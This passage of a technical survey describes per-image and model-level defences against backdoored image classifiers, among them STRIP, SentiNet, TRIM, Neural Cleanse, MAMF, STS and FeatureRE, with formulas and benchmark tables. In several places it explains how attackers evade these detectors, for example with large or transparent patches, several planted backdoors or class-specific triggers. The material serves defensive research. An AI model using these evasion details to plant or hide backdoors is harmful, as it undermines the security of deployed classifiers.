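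An attacker who knows about STRIP can train against it. Gao and colleagues blended each poisoned picture with ten clean ones, gave the blends random labels, and added them to the training data. The trigger still worked 99.95% of the time, and triggered pictures scored about the same as clean ones. However, the clean scores were always above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, while the clean mean in the ordinary attack was 1.11. A defender who looks at the clean scores before setting a threshold would notice this. A more careful attacker might keep them in the usual range, but Gao and colleagues didn't test this.

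### SentiNet: moving the suspicious region

In *SentiNet*, Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) describe a four-step test that looks for the part of an image that controls the classifier's output and tries that part on other images. This avoids fading the trigger, and it works the same way for adversarial patches.

1. *Find other classes in the picture.* An algorithm divides the picture into segments, and the model classifies each one. The defender keeps the two most confident answers that differ from the answer for the whole picture.
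2. *Find the salient region.* A method called Grad-CAM computes a heatmap, ReLU(Σ αₖ·Aᵏ), from the last layers of the network. Each Aᵏ is a map of where the network detects one feature, and αₖ is the average slope of the class score with respect to that map. The defender keeps the area where the heatmap exceeds 15% of its maximum. They also subtract the areas that support the classes from step 1, because the heatmap for a triggered face may cover both the patch and the face.
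3. *Paste the region on clean pictures.* The defender counts how many of about 100 clean pictures now get the suspect picture's label. They then fill the same area with an inert pattern, such as random noise, and record the model's average confidence.
4. *Compare the two numbers with those of clean pictures.* The defender plots the count against the confidence for regions from clean pictures and fits a curve along the edge of these points. A new point is an attack if it lies beyond the curve by more than a set distance, which is the average distance of the clean points that fall outside it.

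The inert pattern is there because any large region hides most of the picture underneath. These invented figures show how the two measurements work together:

| Region | Clean pictures fooled, of 100 | Average confidence with noise instead | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sticker on a stop sign | 96 | 0.90 | The region controls the answer |
| Small part of a clean sign | 4 | 0.90 | The region has little influence |
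| Face that fills most of the picture | 70 | 0.35 | The region hides the other picture |

Only the first row combines a high count with high confidence. A threshold on the count alone would probably flag the face as well.

Chou and colleagues tested the method on three networks from earlier papers. They counted only attacks that had actually fooled the model.

| Network | Attack | True positive rate | False positive rate |
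|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, Trojaned after training | Trojan trigger in a corner | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Road signs, poisoned training data | Yellow flower on a stop sign | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet, untampered | Adversarial patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, untampered | Two adversarial patches | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, untampered | Printed patch, filmed | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The result is weakest for poisoned road signs, the case closest to the sticker attack described at the start. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the sign network's coarse heatmap, which has 12 × 12 cells, compared with 16 × 16 for the face network. A coarse mask includes parts of the sign as well as the flower, which makes the pasting test less reliable.

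Patch size is a more basic limit on the test. SentiNet still detected the digital adversarial patch, which covered about a quarter of each picture. With larger patches, the inert pattern also hides the object, so the classifier's confidence drops and the image's point moves towards those of clean images. Chou and colleagues found that large, partly transparent patches could escape the test and still fool the classifier about 90% of the time. The test may also miss patches that work only on particular pictures or consist of separate pieces.

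Some harmless objects can also dominate a classifier's prediction. Chou and colleagues mention that a large enough photograph of a real toaster can do this in the same way as the toaster patch. Comparison with the inert pattern should prevent false alarms for most large objects. A small and very distinctive object, such as a natural Trojan, would still make the classifier mislabel many clean pictures and trigger an alarm, even though nobody had tampered with the model. STRIP has a similar weakness when a bold, high-contrast object remains dominant after blending.

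An attacker could try to hide the patch from the heatmap. Chou and colleagues optimized patches both to fool the network and to keep the heatmap from highlighting them, trying different weights for the two goals. At the best weighting, only about 10% of attempts achieved both. They tested this only on an untampered network, and an attacker who also controls the training might be able to weaken the heatmap more.

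SentiNet takes about 2.5 seconds per picture, most of it spent on segmentation. Chou and colleagues consider this acceptable for recognizing a face at runtime but too slow for a self-driving car. SentiNet requires white-box access because it uses Grad-CAM, which needs the network's gradients, although Gao and colleagues list it as a black-box method.

### Five measurements from labels alone

Fu and colleagues also move parts of pictures, but they don't search for a salient region. They copy the centre of one picture into the same place in another and look only at the predicted label, so the method works even when a service returns no probabilities. The defender needs 30 clean pictures to build the detector.

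| Metric | Picture given to the model | Label it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Clean picture with the incoming picture's centre | The incoming picture's |
| Weakness | Clean picture with the incoming picture's centre | The clean picture's |
| Sensitivity | Incoming picture with a clean picture's centre | The incoming picture's |
| Inverse sensitivity | Incoming picture with a clean picture's centre | The clean picture's |
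| Noise invariance | Incoming picture with random noise | The incoming picture's |

Each metric is the share of the 30 trials in which the two labels agree. If a stop sign has a white square in the corner, the square remains when clean centres replace the sign's own. The model therefore keeps giving the target class, so sensitivity is close to 1 and inverse sensitivity is close to 0. A clean stop sign would take on the label of whatever replaced its centre. If the trigger is in the middle of the picture, robustness and weakness detect it instead.

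The defender doesn't know how large the centre should be, so Fu and colleagues use 16 sizes, from 10% to 90% of the picture's height, and 16 noise levels. Each metric becomes a list of 16 numbers. A novelty detector for each metric learns what these lists look like for the 30 clean pictures. It uses the *local outlier factor*, which compares how crowded the space around a point is with how crowded it is around the point's neighbours. A sixth detector combines the five results into one score, and a low score is suspicious. The threshold is

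threshold = μ − h·σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the clean scores. The defender chooses h by trying values on another 100 clean pictures and reading off the false positive rate.

| Attack | AUC, five metrics | AUC, STRIP | True positive rate, five metrics | False positive rate, five metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs, white square | 0.969 | 0.932 | 98.1% | 2.95% |
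| Road signs, trigger in random positions | 0.988 | 0.845 | 99.75% | 1.01% |
| Faces, sunglasses | 0.986 | 0.918 | 91.55% | 0.95% |
| Digits, each becomes the next | 0.938 | 0.457 | 100% | 7.6% |
| CIFAR-10, slight warp of the whole picture | 0.924 | 0.510 | 87.14% | 11.2% |

Across all 15 attacks, the method's AUC was between 0.924 and 0.992, while STRIP's was between 0.402 and 0.967. The five metrics also work against the attack that relabels each digit as the next, because pasting keeps part of the original picture intact. Detecting the warp attack depends mostly on the noise metric, without which the AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.508.

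The misses are less harmful than you would expect from the true positive rates. With lipstick as the trigger, the method missed 11.3% of triggered faces, but the attack success rate after filtering was only 2.85%. Many of the missed images had failed to activate the backdoor, so the model treated them much like clean ones.

The drawback is the number of queries. Each of the 16 settings takes 30 queries for the first two metrics together, 30 for the next two and 30 for the noise. Including the ordinary prediction, that makes 1,441 queries per picture, compared with 11 for STRIP with ten blends. At the 4.6 milliseconds per prediction that Gao and colleagues measured, running them one after another would take nearly 7 seconds. Batching would reduce the time, but a defender charged per query would still pay for all of them.

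### Other changes and other signals

Five further methods replace the blending or pasting with something else. Each still ends in a score and a threshold.

*TrojDef* adds random noise to the picture several times and records the model's confidence each time. It combines these values into a bound on the confidence and flags the picture if the bound is too high, on the assumption that noise disturbs ordinary features more than the trigger. That assumption fits a solid patch better than a subtle warp. In tests by Fu and colleagues, some noise levels disabled the warp but left the ordinary features intact, so the model's output was less stable on triggered pictures than on clean ones. Their novelty detector can flag pictures whose output is either more or less stable than that of clean pictures.

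*SCALE-UP* (2023) makes several brighter copies of an image by multiplying all its pixel values by different factors and capping the results at the maximum. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label, so it is 0.8 if four out of five do. A score above the threshold is suspicious. A white square trigger is already at the maximum, so it stays the same while the rest of the image washes out, but scaling can change a dark or delicately coloured trigger.

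*TeCo* (2023) applies different kinds of damage to an image, such as blur, noise and compression, each at increasing severity, and records the severity at which the predicted label first changes. The score is the standard deviation of these severities. A clean image's label might change at levels 3, 3, 4 and 3, which gives 0.4. A triggered image might withstand two kinds of damage better than the others, with its label changing at levels 1, 5, 5 and 2, which gives 1.8. The method flags images with high scores. Like SCALE-UP, it needs only the predicted labels.

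The remaining two methods use values from inside the network. *MISA* calculates how much each feature contributes to the prediction and flags a picture whose contributions are unusual compared with those of clean pictures. *Beatrix* (2022) multiplies the activations of different channels with one another to form a Gram matrix, which records which features occur together. It scores a picture by how far these values deviate from the usual ones for clean pictures of the predicted class, and it sets the threshold using the deviations of clean pictures. Beatrix can detect a trigger that changes from picture to picture, but it requires white-box access and clean examples of each class.

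### Removing a region instead of moving it

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, September 2026) presented TRIM, which needs neither clean images nor access to the network's internals. TRIM erases one region of an image at a time and checks whether the classification changes.

TRIM first divides the picture into regions with a general segmentation model. It ignores any region that covers more than 25% of the picture, since these are probably the main object or the background. It erases each remaining region and fills the gap, either from the surrounding pixels or, for larger pictures, with an image generator. If the classifier's label changes, TRIM flags the region. It then fills in all the flagged regions of the original picture and returns the classifier's label for the result. Each region's score is therefore 0 or 1, and the adjustable thresholds are the size limit and the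 similarity at which TRIM treats a region as one it has seen before.

SentiNet checks whether a region of an image is enough to produce the same prediction in other images, while TRIM checks whether the prediction for the original image depends on that region. A correct prediction can also depend on a small harmless object, such as a distant bird in a picture of the sky, so TRIM may erase the object the model should recognize.

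The comparison uses 3 × 3 pixel triggers and three earlier defences. ShrinkPad shrinks and pads the picture, ZIP rebuilds it with an image generator, and FLARE was designed to clean datasets. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success, averaged over five attacks.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9%, 97.9% | 81.6%, 78.5% |
| ShrinkPad | 73.3%, 8.8% | 63.0%, 38.4% |
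| ZIP | 80.2%, 35.2% | 61.5%, 42.6% |
| FLARE | 70.4%, 18.6% | 60.2%, 13.5% |
| TRIM | 85.8%, 3.8% | 76.8%, 5.1% |

TRIM had the best averages, although ZIP did better against one of the CIFAR-10 attacks. On ImageNet-10, one of the five attacks succeeded only 10.5% of the time without a defence, about the rate of random guessing among ten classes, so it can't help compare the defences. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy didn't test STRIP, SentiNet, SCALE-UP, TeCo or Beatrix, so the results don't show whether TRIM beats the other per-image tests in this section.

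With 7 × 7 triggers on CIFAR-10, the average attack success after TRIM was 1.1%. When the trigger changed with each picture, 16.3% of attacks still succeeded. The false positive rate, where reported, was between 2.9% and 6.2%, which is high for a filter that examines every picture. A trigger that covers more than a quarter of the picture in one piece should escape entirely, because TRIM never checks a region of that size.

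TRIM can also miss the triggers when an image contains two. If either alone produces the target class, erasing one leaves the prediction unchanged, so TRIM flags neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge this kind of failure, though in their test with two triggers, attack success fell from 91.6% to 3.5%.

TRIM stores the features of regions it has checked and reuses the results for similar regions. After 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, only about 10% of the regions still needed erasing and filling. Setting the similarity limit too low is risky. In one test on ImageNet-10, lowering it from 0.95 to 0.80 reduced clean accuracy from 73.1% to 24.9%, presumably because TRIM reused a trigger's result for harmless regions. The defence took about seven seconds per picture in most of those tests. Simpler segmenting and filling methods are much faster.

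### From flagged pictures to a verdict on a batch

When triggered pictures are rare, a single flag is weak evidence that a picture contains a trigger. A test with a 1% false positive rate flags about 10 of every 1,000 clean pictures, so 10 flags among 1,000 pictures are no reason to suspect an attack. A much higher count would be.

If each clean picture has probability p of a false alarm, independently of the others, the number of flags among n clean pictures follows a binomial distribution:

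mean = n·p, standard deviation = √(n·p·(1 − p))

In a batch of n = 1,000 clean pictures, each with a probability p = 0.01 of being flagged, the mean number of flags is 10 and the standard deviation is 3.1. A count of 25 is 4.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of 25 or more flags is about 4 in 100,000. A normal approximation gives about 1 in a million, which is too low because the distribution has a longer tail on the high side. A camera that takes 10,000 pictures a day fills ten batches daily, so if all its pictures were clean, a batch would reach 25 flags by chance about once every six and a half years.

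This turns the per-image test into a batch test that counts flags, with a threshold of 25. It can detect a fairly small attack. If the per-image test catches 90% of triggered pictures, 17 of them among 1,000 are enough to raise the expected count to 25. An attacker who submits one triggered picture will barely change the count, but the per-image flag may still stop that picture.

The calculation depends heavily on the pictures being independent, and pictures from a camera rarely are. Suppose the 1,000 pictures are really 50 scenes of 20 nearly identical frames, and the test flags either all the frames of a scene or none. The expected number of flags is still 10, but the standard deviation rises to 14, and the chance of 25 or more is about 9%. A defender should therefore count scenes or separate visits instead of frames. Chou and colleagues propose taking a majority vote over ten frames. The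 vote gave the right result throughout their two videos of a banana, with and without the printed patch, but it calls for the same caution because successive frames tend to share errors.

The assumed false positive rate also has to be accurate. If the defender estimated the threshold from a small sample, the true rate might be 2% rather than 1%, in which case the expected count is 20 and 25 flags are unremarkable. Fog, a dirty lens or a new kind of road sign could also raise the rate. Before blaming an attacker, the defender can check that the test still flags about 1% of recent images known to be clean.

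The predicted labels help to explain an unusual number of flagged pictures. Most attacks have a single target class, so flagged pictures that contain the trigger should share a label, whereas those flagged because of fog would probably have many different labels. If 16 of the 25 flagged pictures are labeled "speed limit" but show other traffic signs, the defender has good reason to look for an object that appears in all 16.

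## Recovering the trigger with clean validation images

A defender who has a model and some clean, labelled images can look for a trigger before deploying the model. Since they have never seen the trigger, they use trigger inversion, which searches for a pattern that makes the model assign clean images to a given class. Such a pattern exists for every class if it can cover enough of the image, but a backdoor's target class should need only an unusually small one.

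### Neural Cleanse and its anomaly index

In Neural Cleanse (2019), Wang and colleagues start from an upper limit. If a trigger T sends every image to class t, the smallest change that does so can't be larger than T:

δ(any class → t) ≤ |T|

Here δ is the size of that smallest change. It should be much larger for a class without a trigger, because the pattern has to outweigh the real content of every picture.

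The search uses the formula for placing a trigger, x' = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. For each class t, it looks for the mask m and pattern Δ that minimize

Σ loss(x', t) + λ·|m|

where the sum runs over the clean images x. The loss is low when the model assigns the patched images to t. The second term is the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values, multiplied by a weight λ. If λ is too high, the search returns a tiny mask that converts few images, and if it is too low, the mask is larger than it needs to be. Neural Cleanse therefore adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern converts more than 99% of the images. This makes the mask sizes comparable, since every class's pattern has to do the same job.

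The defender then measures how far each size lies from the median, using the same scaled distance as SCAn:

index = |size − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

Multiplying the median absolute deviation by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its anomaly index exceeds 2.

Suppose a model has ten classes with mask sizes 12, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 85. The median is 71. The distances from it are 59, 11, 7, 5, 1, 1, 4, 7, 9 and 14, and their median is 7. The index of the first class is

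59 ÷ (1.4826 × 7) = 5.7

so Neural Cleanse flags it. The next smallest mask has an index of 11 ÷ 10.4 = 1.1 and passes.

An ordinary standard deviation would work less well here because the outlier increases it, whereas the median and the MAD hardly change when one class is extreme. The mean of these sizes is 66.2 and the standard deviation is 20.5, so the first class would score only 2.6. With ten classes, no value can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean.

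Wang and colleagues tested six Trojaned models. Four had a white square planted through poisoned training data, and two were made with the 2018 Trojaning attack. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean models had an index below 2. In the table below, trigger size is the sum of the mask values, which for a solid patch is the number of pixels.

| Model | Classes | Attacker's trigger | Recovered mask | Clean classes flagged |
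|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0 |
| German road signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0 |
| Faces from YouTube | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 23 |
| Faces of 65 people | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0 |
| Faces, Trojaning attack, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 1 |
| Faces, Trojaning attack, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues argue that the 23 flagged clean classes were easier to reach than the others and that a warning about them is useful. But a cut-off of 2 would flag roughly 23 out of 1,282 by chance.

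The recovered pattern often differs from the attacker's trigger. In the first four models, it appeared in the right place but had missing pixels or odd colours. In the last two, it appeared elsewhere and was less than a fifth of the size of the real trigger. Even so, all the recovered patterns converted more than 97.5% of images. The search finds whatever small pattern activates the backdoor, which is enough to identify the target class, but the defender may still not know what sticker to look for.

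The recovered pattern is also enough to repair a model. Wang and colleagues retrained each model for one pass on 10% of its original training images, adding the recovered pattern to a fifth of them and keeping the correct labels. For the dataset of 65 people's faces, which had few training images, they used all of them. After retraining, the original triggers succeeded at most 6.7% of the time. When they retrained the four models with white-square triggers on clean images only, the triggers still succeeded more than 93% of the time.

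Searching every class of the YouTube model took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the search could take up to 17 days for their largest models. To shorten it, they stopped each search early, kept the 100 classes with the smallest masks, and completed the search only for those and for another 100 chosen at random to estimate the MAD. This took 1.3 hours and gave almost the same index for the target class, 3.92 instead of 3.91.

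### When the target's mask doesn't stand out

In the worked example, Neural Cleanse flags a mask only if it is smaller than about 50. A trigger that needs a mask of 55 is not flagged, even though its mask is still the smallest of the ten. An attacker can avoid detection by using a larger trigger. On German road signs, the index fell below 2 when the white square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the picture. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for the YouTube faces. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes, because clean classes need larger masks when there are more classes to convert.

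Planting several backdoors with different targets also hides them. If five of the ten classes had masks of 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16, and the other five had 72, 75, 78, 80 and 85, the median would be 44 and the MAD 31. The smallest mask would have an index of only 0.7. In the road-sign model, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes had a trigger. The search still worked, and every infected class had a smaller mask than every clean one. Only the outlier rule failed, so a defender who looks at the recovered patterns could still notice the backdoors.

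Several triggers can also share one target class. Wang and colleagues planted nine such triggers, each a white square in a different position. One round of searching and retraining found and disabled only one of them, but three rounds reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%.

A backdoor that works on only one source class is harder to find. If a trigger turns pictures of a 4 into a 5 but leaves other digits alone, it converts about one in nine of the images that Neural Cleanse uses for class 5. To convert 99% of them, the recovered pattern must also work on the other eight digits, so its mask may be as large as that of a clean class. The defender can instead run a separate search for each pair of source and target classes. Wang and colleagues detected a one-class backdoor in digits this way, but they tested only one pair. On German road signs, the number of searches would rise from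 43 to 43 × 42 = 1,806.

### Fixing the patch and counting the converted images

In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020) also search each pair of classes, but they fix the size and position of a square patch, optimize only its colours, and measure the share of images it converts. They call this share the *maximum achievable misclassification fraction*, or MAMF. Neural Cleanse instead fixes the share of images to convert and measures the size of the mask.

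The procedure for one pair has three steps:

1. Take clean images of the source class that the model classifies correctly, and choose a square in the top left corner.
2. Adjust the colours in the square to raise the total probability of the target class over all these images. The share of images that the model now assigns to the target class is the MAMF.
3. Repeat with squares from 8% to 22% of the picture's width, which on a 32 × 32 image means 3 to 7 pixels, and average the results.

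The model's score is the highest average conversion rate, taken across square sizes, for any pair of classes. Suppose that for dogs and airplanes, squares of increasing size convert 55%, 80%, 95%, 100% and 100% of the images, which averages 0.86. If the best pair in a clean model gives 5%, 15%, 30%, 50% and 70%, its score is 0.34. A threshold of 0.7 separates the two models.

This score doesn't depend on the other classes, so planting many backdoors doesn't make them harder to detect. It does depend on the size of the square. A large enough square could hold a small picture of the target class, which would convert images to that class in any model. Xiang and colleagues suggest setting the size of the largest square so that about half the class pairs reach a modest share of converted images, such as 40%.

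Xiang and colleagues tested nine attacks on five datasets, using objects such as a butterfly, a rainbow and a tennis ball as triggers. Each attack had one source class. In all nine cases, the test gave the Trojaned model a much higher score than its clean counterpart, and any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 separated the two groups. The test also identified the correct pair of classes each time. However, they derived that threshold range from the same 18 models, so it may not fit a new dataset.

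Neural Cleanse detected only two of the nine attacks, even though Xiang and colleagues adjusted λ for each one using their knowledge of the true target. In those two cases, the trigger also worked on classes that the attacker hadn't chosen. The comparison is weak evidence about ordinary backdoors, because the standard form of Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger works on every class. Xiang and colleagues also applied their own test to three attacks that used every class except the target as a source, and it detected those too.

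The test needs enough clean images. A 7 × 7 square has 147 colour values to adjust, so it can easily fool even a clean model on a handful of images. With more than ten images per class, the scores of a clean model and a Trojaned one differed clearly, but with fewer, the clean model's score rose quickly. Xiang and colleagues recommend a lower threshold when there are fewer images. This seems to be a mistake, since higher scores for clean models require a higher threshold.

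### One search for the whole model

Searching every pair is expensive. A model with ten classes has 90 pairs, and five square sizes make 450 searches. With 100 classes, there are 9,900 pairs. Harikumar and colleagues designed their Scalable Trojan Scanner, or STS, to avoid searching by class at all. They observe that a working trigger makes the model give nearly the same output for every image, whatever the target class is. STS therefore looks for a patch that minimizes the differences between outputs:

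Σ ‖f(x'ⱼ) − f(x'ₖ)‖ + λ·|α|

The sum runs over all pairs of patched images, and f gives the model's class probabilities. The matrix α contains the opacity of each pixel in the patch, so the second term favours small or faint patches. The images don't need labels, because the search compares outputs only with one another.

STS then calculates the share of patched images that the model assigns to each class and computes the entropy of those shares. Low entropy is suspicious, as in STRIP, but here it means that the model assigns nearly all the images to one class.

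The threshold comes from an assumption about the attack. If the trigger converts at least a share 1 − δ of the images and there are C classes, the entropy is highest when the remaining images spread evenly over the other classes. The score of a Trojaned model can therefore be at most

−(1 − δ)·log₂(1 − δ) − δ·log₂(δ/(C − 1))

For a trigger that works 99% of the time, the limit is 0.014 + 0.098 = 0.112 with ten classes and 0.135 with 43. The limit assumes that the search finds a pattern as effective as the real trigger.

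Harikumar and colleagues compared STS with Neural Cleanse on 50 clean and 50 Trojaned models for each of two datasets. The triggers worked in any position and on images from every class.

| Dataset | Entropy, clean models | Entropy, Trojaned models | Neural Cleanse index, clean models | Neural Cleanse index, Trojaned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German road signs | 4.85 to 5.04 | 0 to 0.011 | 0.73 to 23.30 | 11.64 to 71.08 |
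| CIFAR-10 | 2.55 to 3.32 | 0 to 0.01 | 0.68 to 2.56 | 22.98 to 244.94 |

STS classified every model correctly. Neural Cleanse had a reported F1 score of 0.68 on road signs and 0.96 on CIFAR-10. The F1 score is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of Trojaned models flagged, FP the number of clean models flagged and FN the number of Trojaned models missed. Every Trojaned model had an index far above 2, so Neural Cleanse missed none of them, and its score of 0.68 means that it flagged about 47 of the 50 clean road-sign models.

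On CIFAR-10, the errors came only from the choice of cut-off, since any value between 2.56 and 22.98 would have separated the clean and backdoored models perfectly. On road signs, the two groups' ranges overlap, so no cut-off would have separated them perfectly.

STS took about 2 hours to check ten road-sign models, while Neural Cleanse took more than 9. The models were small networks with two convolutional layers, which classified only 67% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the gap might not hold for larger networks. STS also assumes that the trigger makes the model assign all images to a single target class. If the trigger instead makes the model classify each digit as the next one up, the predictions are as varied as before, and the entropy stays high. A trigger that works on only one source class causes the same problem.

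To see how many patterns activate a backdoor, Harikumar and colleagues ran the search 50 times on each of ten models with 2 × 2 triggers. The results usually formed four to six clusters, and all the patterns were about equally effective. The pattern closest to the real trigger differed from it by 0.17 on average, on a colour scale from 0 to 1. A defender who runs the search once may therefore get a working pattern that looks very different from the attacker's.

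The three methods differ in what they hold fixed and what they measure:

| Method | One search for | Held fixed | Score | Suspicious value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Each target class | Share of images converted | Mask size compared with other classes | Small mask with an index above 2 |
| MAMF | Each pair of classes and each patch size | Size and position of the patch | Share of images converted | Above a threshold of 0.6 to 0.8 |
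| STS | The whole model | Largest patch allowed | Entropy of the predicted classes | Below 0.112 for ten classes |

### An independent test, and triggers that move

In 2020, Karra and colleagues, who were not promoting a detector of their own, applied Neural Cleanse to the digit classifiers they had built with the TrojAI software. On average, it detected 20.59% of the models whose trigger was an upside-down letter lambda and 13.16% of those whose trigger was a random pattern of black and white pixels.

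These rates are far below those in the original paper, but the attack was different. Every trigger affected only 4s, which the model then classified as 5s, and the standard form of Neural Cleanse isn't designed for such a backdoor. Karra and colleagues also tested no clean models, so the false positive rate is unknown. If Neural Cleanse also flagged 15% of clean digit classifiers, detecting 13% to 21% of Trojaned ones would be little evidence that it can distinguish the two.

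They report that Neural Cleanse did better when the trigger was always in the same place. For the lambda without rotation, it flagged 51 of 260 models (20%) with a fixed trigger and 19 of 134 (14%) with a moving one. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Movement can still cause problems for a detector that puts its patch in the same place on every image, and the kind of problem depends on how the attacker trained the model.

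If the trigger was always in one corner during training, a patch in another corner may not activate it. Xiang and colleagues trained a model with a butterfly fixed in the bottom left corner. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with the butterfly in that position, 47.8% when it was one row higher, 14.4% when it was one column to the right, and 4.1% when its position was random. A MAMF search in the top left corner would probably miss this backdoor. Xiang and colleagues found that the choice of corner didn't matter when they tried all four, but they tested a model trained with the butterfly in varying positions. Neural Cleanse doesn't have this weakness, because its mask can be anywhere in the picture.

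A defender could repeat the MAMF search across the image. A 7 × 7 square contains a 3 × 3 trigger in any of 25 positions, so 36 overlapping squares are enough to cover all the trigger's positions on a 32 × 32 image. With 90 pairs of classes, the defender would need 3,240 searches for this square size.

Varying the trigger's position during training doesn't by itself defeat Neural Cleanse. The model learns to respond to the trigger in many places, and the search for a fixed patch has to succeed in only one of them. All of Harikumar and colleagues' Trojaned models had triggers of this kind, and Neural Cleanse gave each an anomaly index above 11.

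A trigger that works only on an object, such as a sticker on a road sign, is harder to recover when the sign's position varies between images. A small fixed mask then covers the sign in some images and the background in others. To convert nearly all the images, the mask has to cover every place where the sign might be, which makes it large. The TrojAI programme used many triggers of this type. A defender could avoid the problem by locating the sign in each validation image and placing the mask relative to it.

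A small patch can also fail against a large trigger because it may not have room for the features the model responds to. The room needed varies a lot between triggers. When Xiang and colleagues cropped their triggers around the centre and retested them, the rainbow trigger still succeeded 96.0% of the time at 64% of its original size, but only 29.1% of the time at 36%. A trigger made of scattered bullet holes succeeded only 41.7% of the time at 64%. The MAMF search still detected both backdoors, since it can choose colours that are more effective than a cropped piece of the original.

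### Searching without a mask

Even when the trigger is small and fixed, the optimization may fail to find the smallest pattern. In 2022, Tao, Shen and colleagues, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, traced this to the way Neural Cleanse multiplies the mask by the pattern. The change it makes to a pixel is

x' − x = m·(Δ − x)

Adjusting the colour Δ has no effect where the mask m is 0, and adjusting m has no effect where Δ already equals the image's colour. The search gets little guidance near either point, so it can settle on a poor solution.

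The penalty on the mask also allows many faint changes. A mask with 500 pixels at 0.02 has the same L1 norm as one with 10 pixels at 1. In one test on a clean CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse searched for a pattern that makes the model classify airplanes as dogs. The result changed 725 pixels, most of them slightly, and worked on 66% of the test images. Removing the faintest changes made it much less effective. The new method found a pattern of 39 pixels that worked on 83%.

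It does this by optimizing the change to each pixel directly, with one variable for making the pixel brighter and another for making it darker:

x' = x + 255·s(b₊) − 255·s(b₋), where s(b) = ½·(tanh(b) + 1)

The result is then limited to valid colours. The function s is almost 0 for strongly negative values of b and almost 1 for strongly positive ones, so the change is 0.6 out of 255 at b = −3 and 254 at b = 3. Both ends of the curve are nearly flat, so a pixel tends to stay either unchanged or strongly changed. A single function running from −255 to 255 would pass through zero at its steepest point, and the search would rarely leave a pixel unchanged. The penalty sums a smoother version of s over all pixels instead of a mask.

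Tao, Shen and colleagues compared the methods on eight pairs of classes, using a clean ImageNet model. The Neural Cleanse patterns changed more than 25,000 pixels, about half the picture, and worked on 42% of new images on average. The new patterns changed 432 to 822 pixels and worked on 62%. Finding one also took less than half the time.

Those figures are for natural triggers in clean models, so they don't show that the method detects backdoors better. The anomaly index compares classes with one another. If every mask shrinks by half, the median and the MAD also halve, and the index stays the same. A better search helps only if it shrinks the target class's mask more than the others. Very small natural triggers could also make a clean model look suspicious.

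Tao, Shen and colleagues added their search to K-arm, a leading scanner based on Neural Cleanse, and ran the modified scanner on 300 models from the second to fourth TrojAI rounds. Detection accuracy rose modestly, by 2 percentage points from close to 90%. In two examples they show, the recovered pattern shrank from 381 pixels to 86 and from 616 to 351.

The new search made more difference for WaNet, an attack whose trigger slightly warps the whole picture. On four published WaNet models, Neural Cleanse gave indices between 1.03 and 1.74 and missed all four, while the new search gave indices between 2.25 and 3.15. Tao, Shen and colleagues found that the models had learned to respond to simple features such as curly lines, which a small pattern can imitate. Four models are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the new search's lowest index is only just above the cut-off.

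The TrojAI evaluation team's own patch searches often rediscovered the planted trigger, which gives some support for inversion. The defender still has to decide whether a recovered pattern is planted or natural.

### Searching in the features

Some triggers cannot be reproduced by changing only a small group of pixels. A colour filter or a pattern that changes with each picture may alter every pixel, so the defender can learn little from the size of a mask. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang, Mei and colleagues, also from 2022, introduced FeatureRE, which looks for a fixed pattern in the network's features instead.

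The method divides the network after its last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image into features, and the second part, B, turns the features into a prediction. FeatureRE assumes that a backdoor works by setting a few features to particular values, whatever the others are. This is the flat region described earlier for patches, but in the space of features instead of pixels. For a target class t, FeatureRE minimizes

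loss(B((1 − m)·a + m·v), t)

where a is the list of features of a clean image, m is a mask over the features, and v contains the values that replace them. If a is (0.2, 1.5, 0.7), the mask selects only the third feature and its new value is 4, then B receives (0.2, 1.5, 4). The pattern is suspicious if this replacement sends most images to t.

The search could cheat by choosing feature values that no real picture produces. FeatureRE therefore trains a second network, F, which takes a clean image and returns a triggered version of it. The replacement values v are the average features of F's images. Three limits keep the result plausible:

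- F may change the image only slightly.
- The selected features must have nearly the same values in all of F's images.
- The mask may select at most 5% of the features.

The method alternates between improving F and improving the mask. It searches each pair of source and target classes and flags the model if the recovered trigger succeeds more than 80% of the time. Like MAMF, it applies a threshold to the share of images converted, but it limits size in the features rather than in the picture.

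Wang, Mei and colleagues compared FeatureRE with several earlier scanners, giving each method ten clean images per class. ABS stimulates individual neurons to look for ones that control the output. TABOR extends Neural Cleanse by penalizing patterns that are large, scattered or far from the edge of the image. Each figure below is the share of 40 CIFAR-10 models, 20 clean and 20 Trojaned, that a method classified correctly, so a method that flags nothing scores 50%.

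| Attack | ABS | TABOR | K-arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 95% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Colour filter | 83% | 55% | 50% | 93% |
| WaNet warp | 78% | 50% | 73% | 93% |
| Trigger that changes with each picture | 58% | 50% | 55% | 95% |

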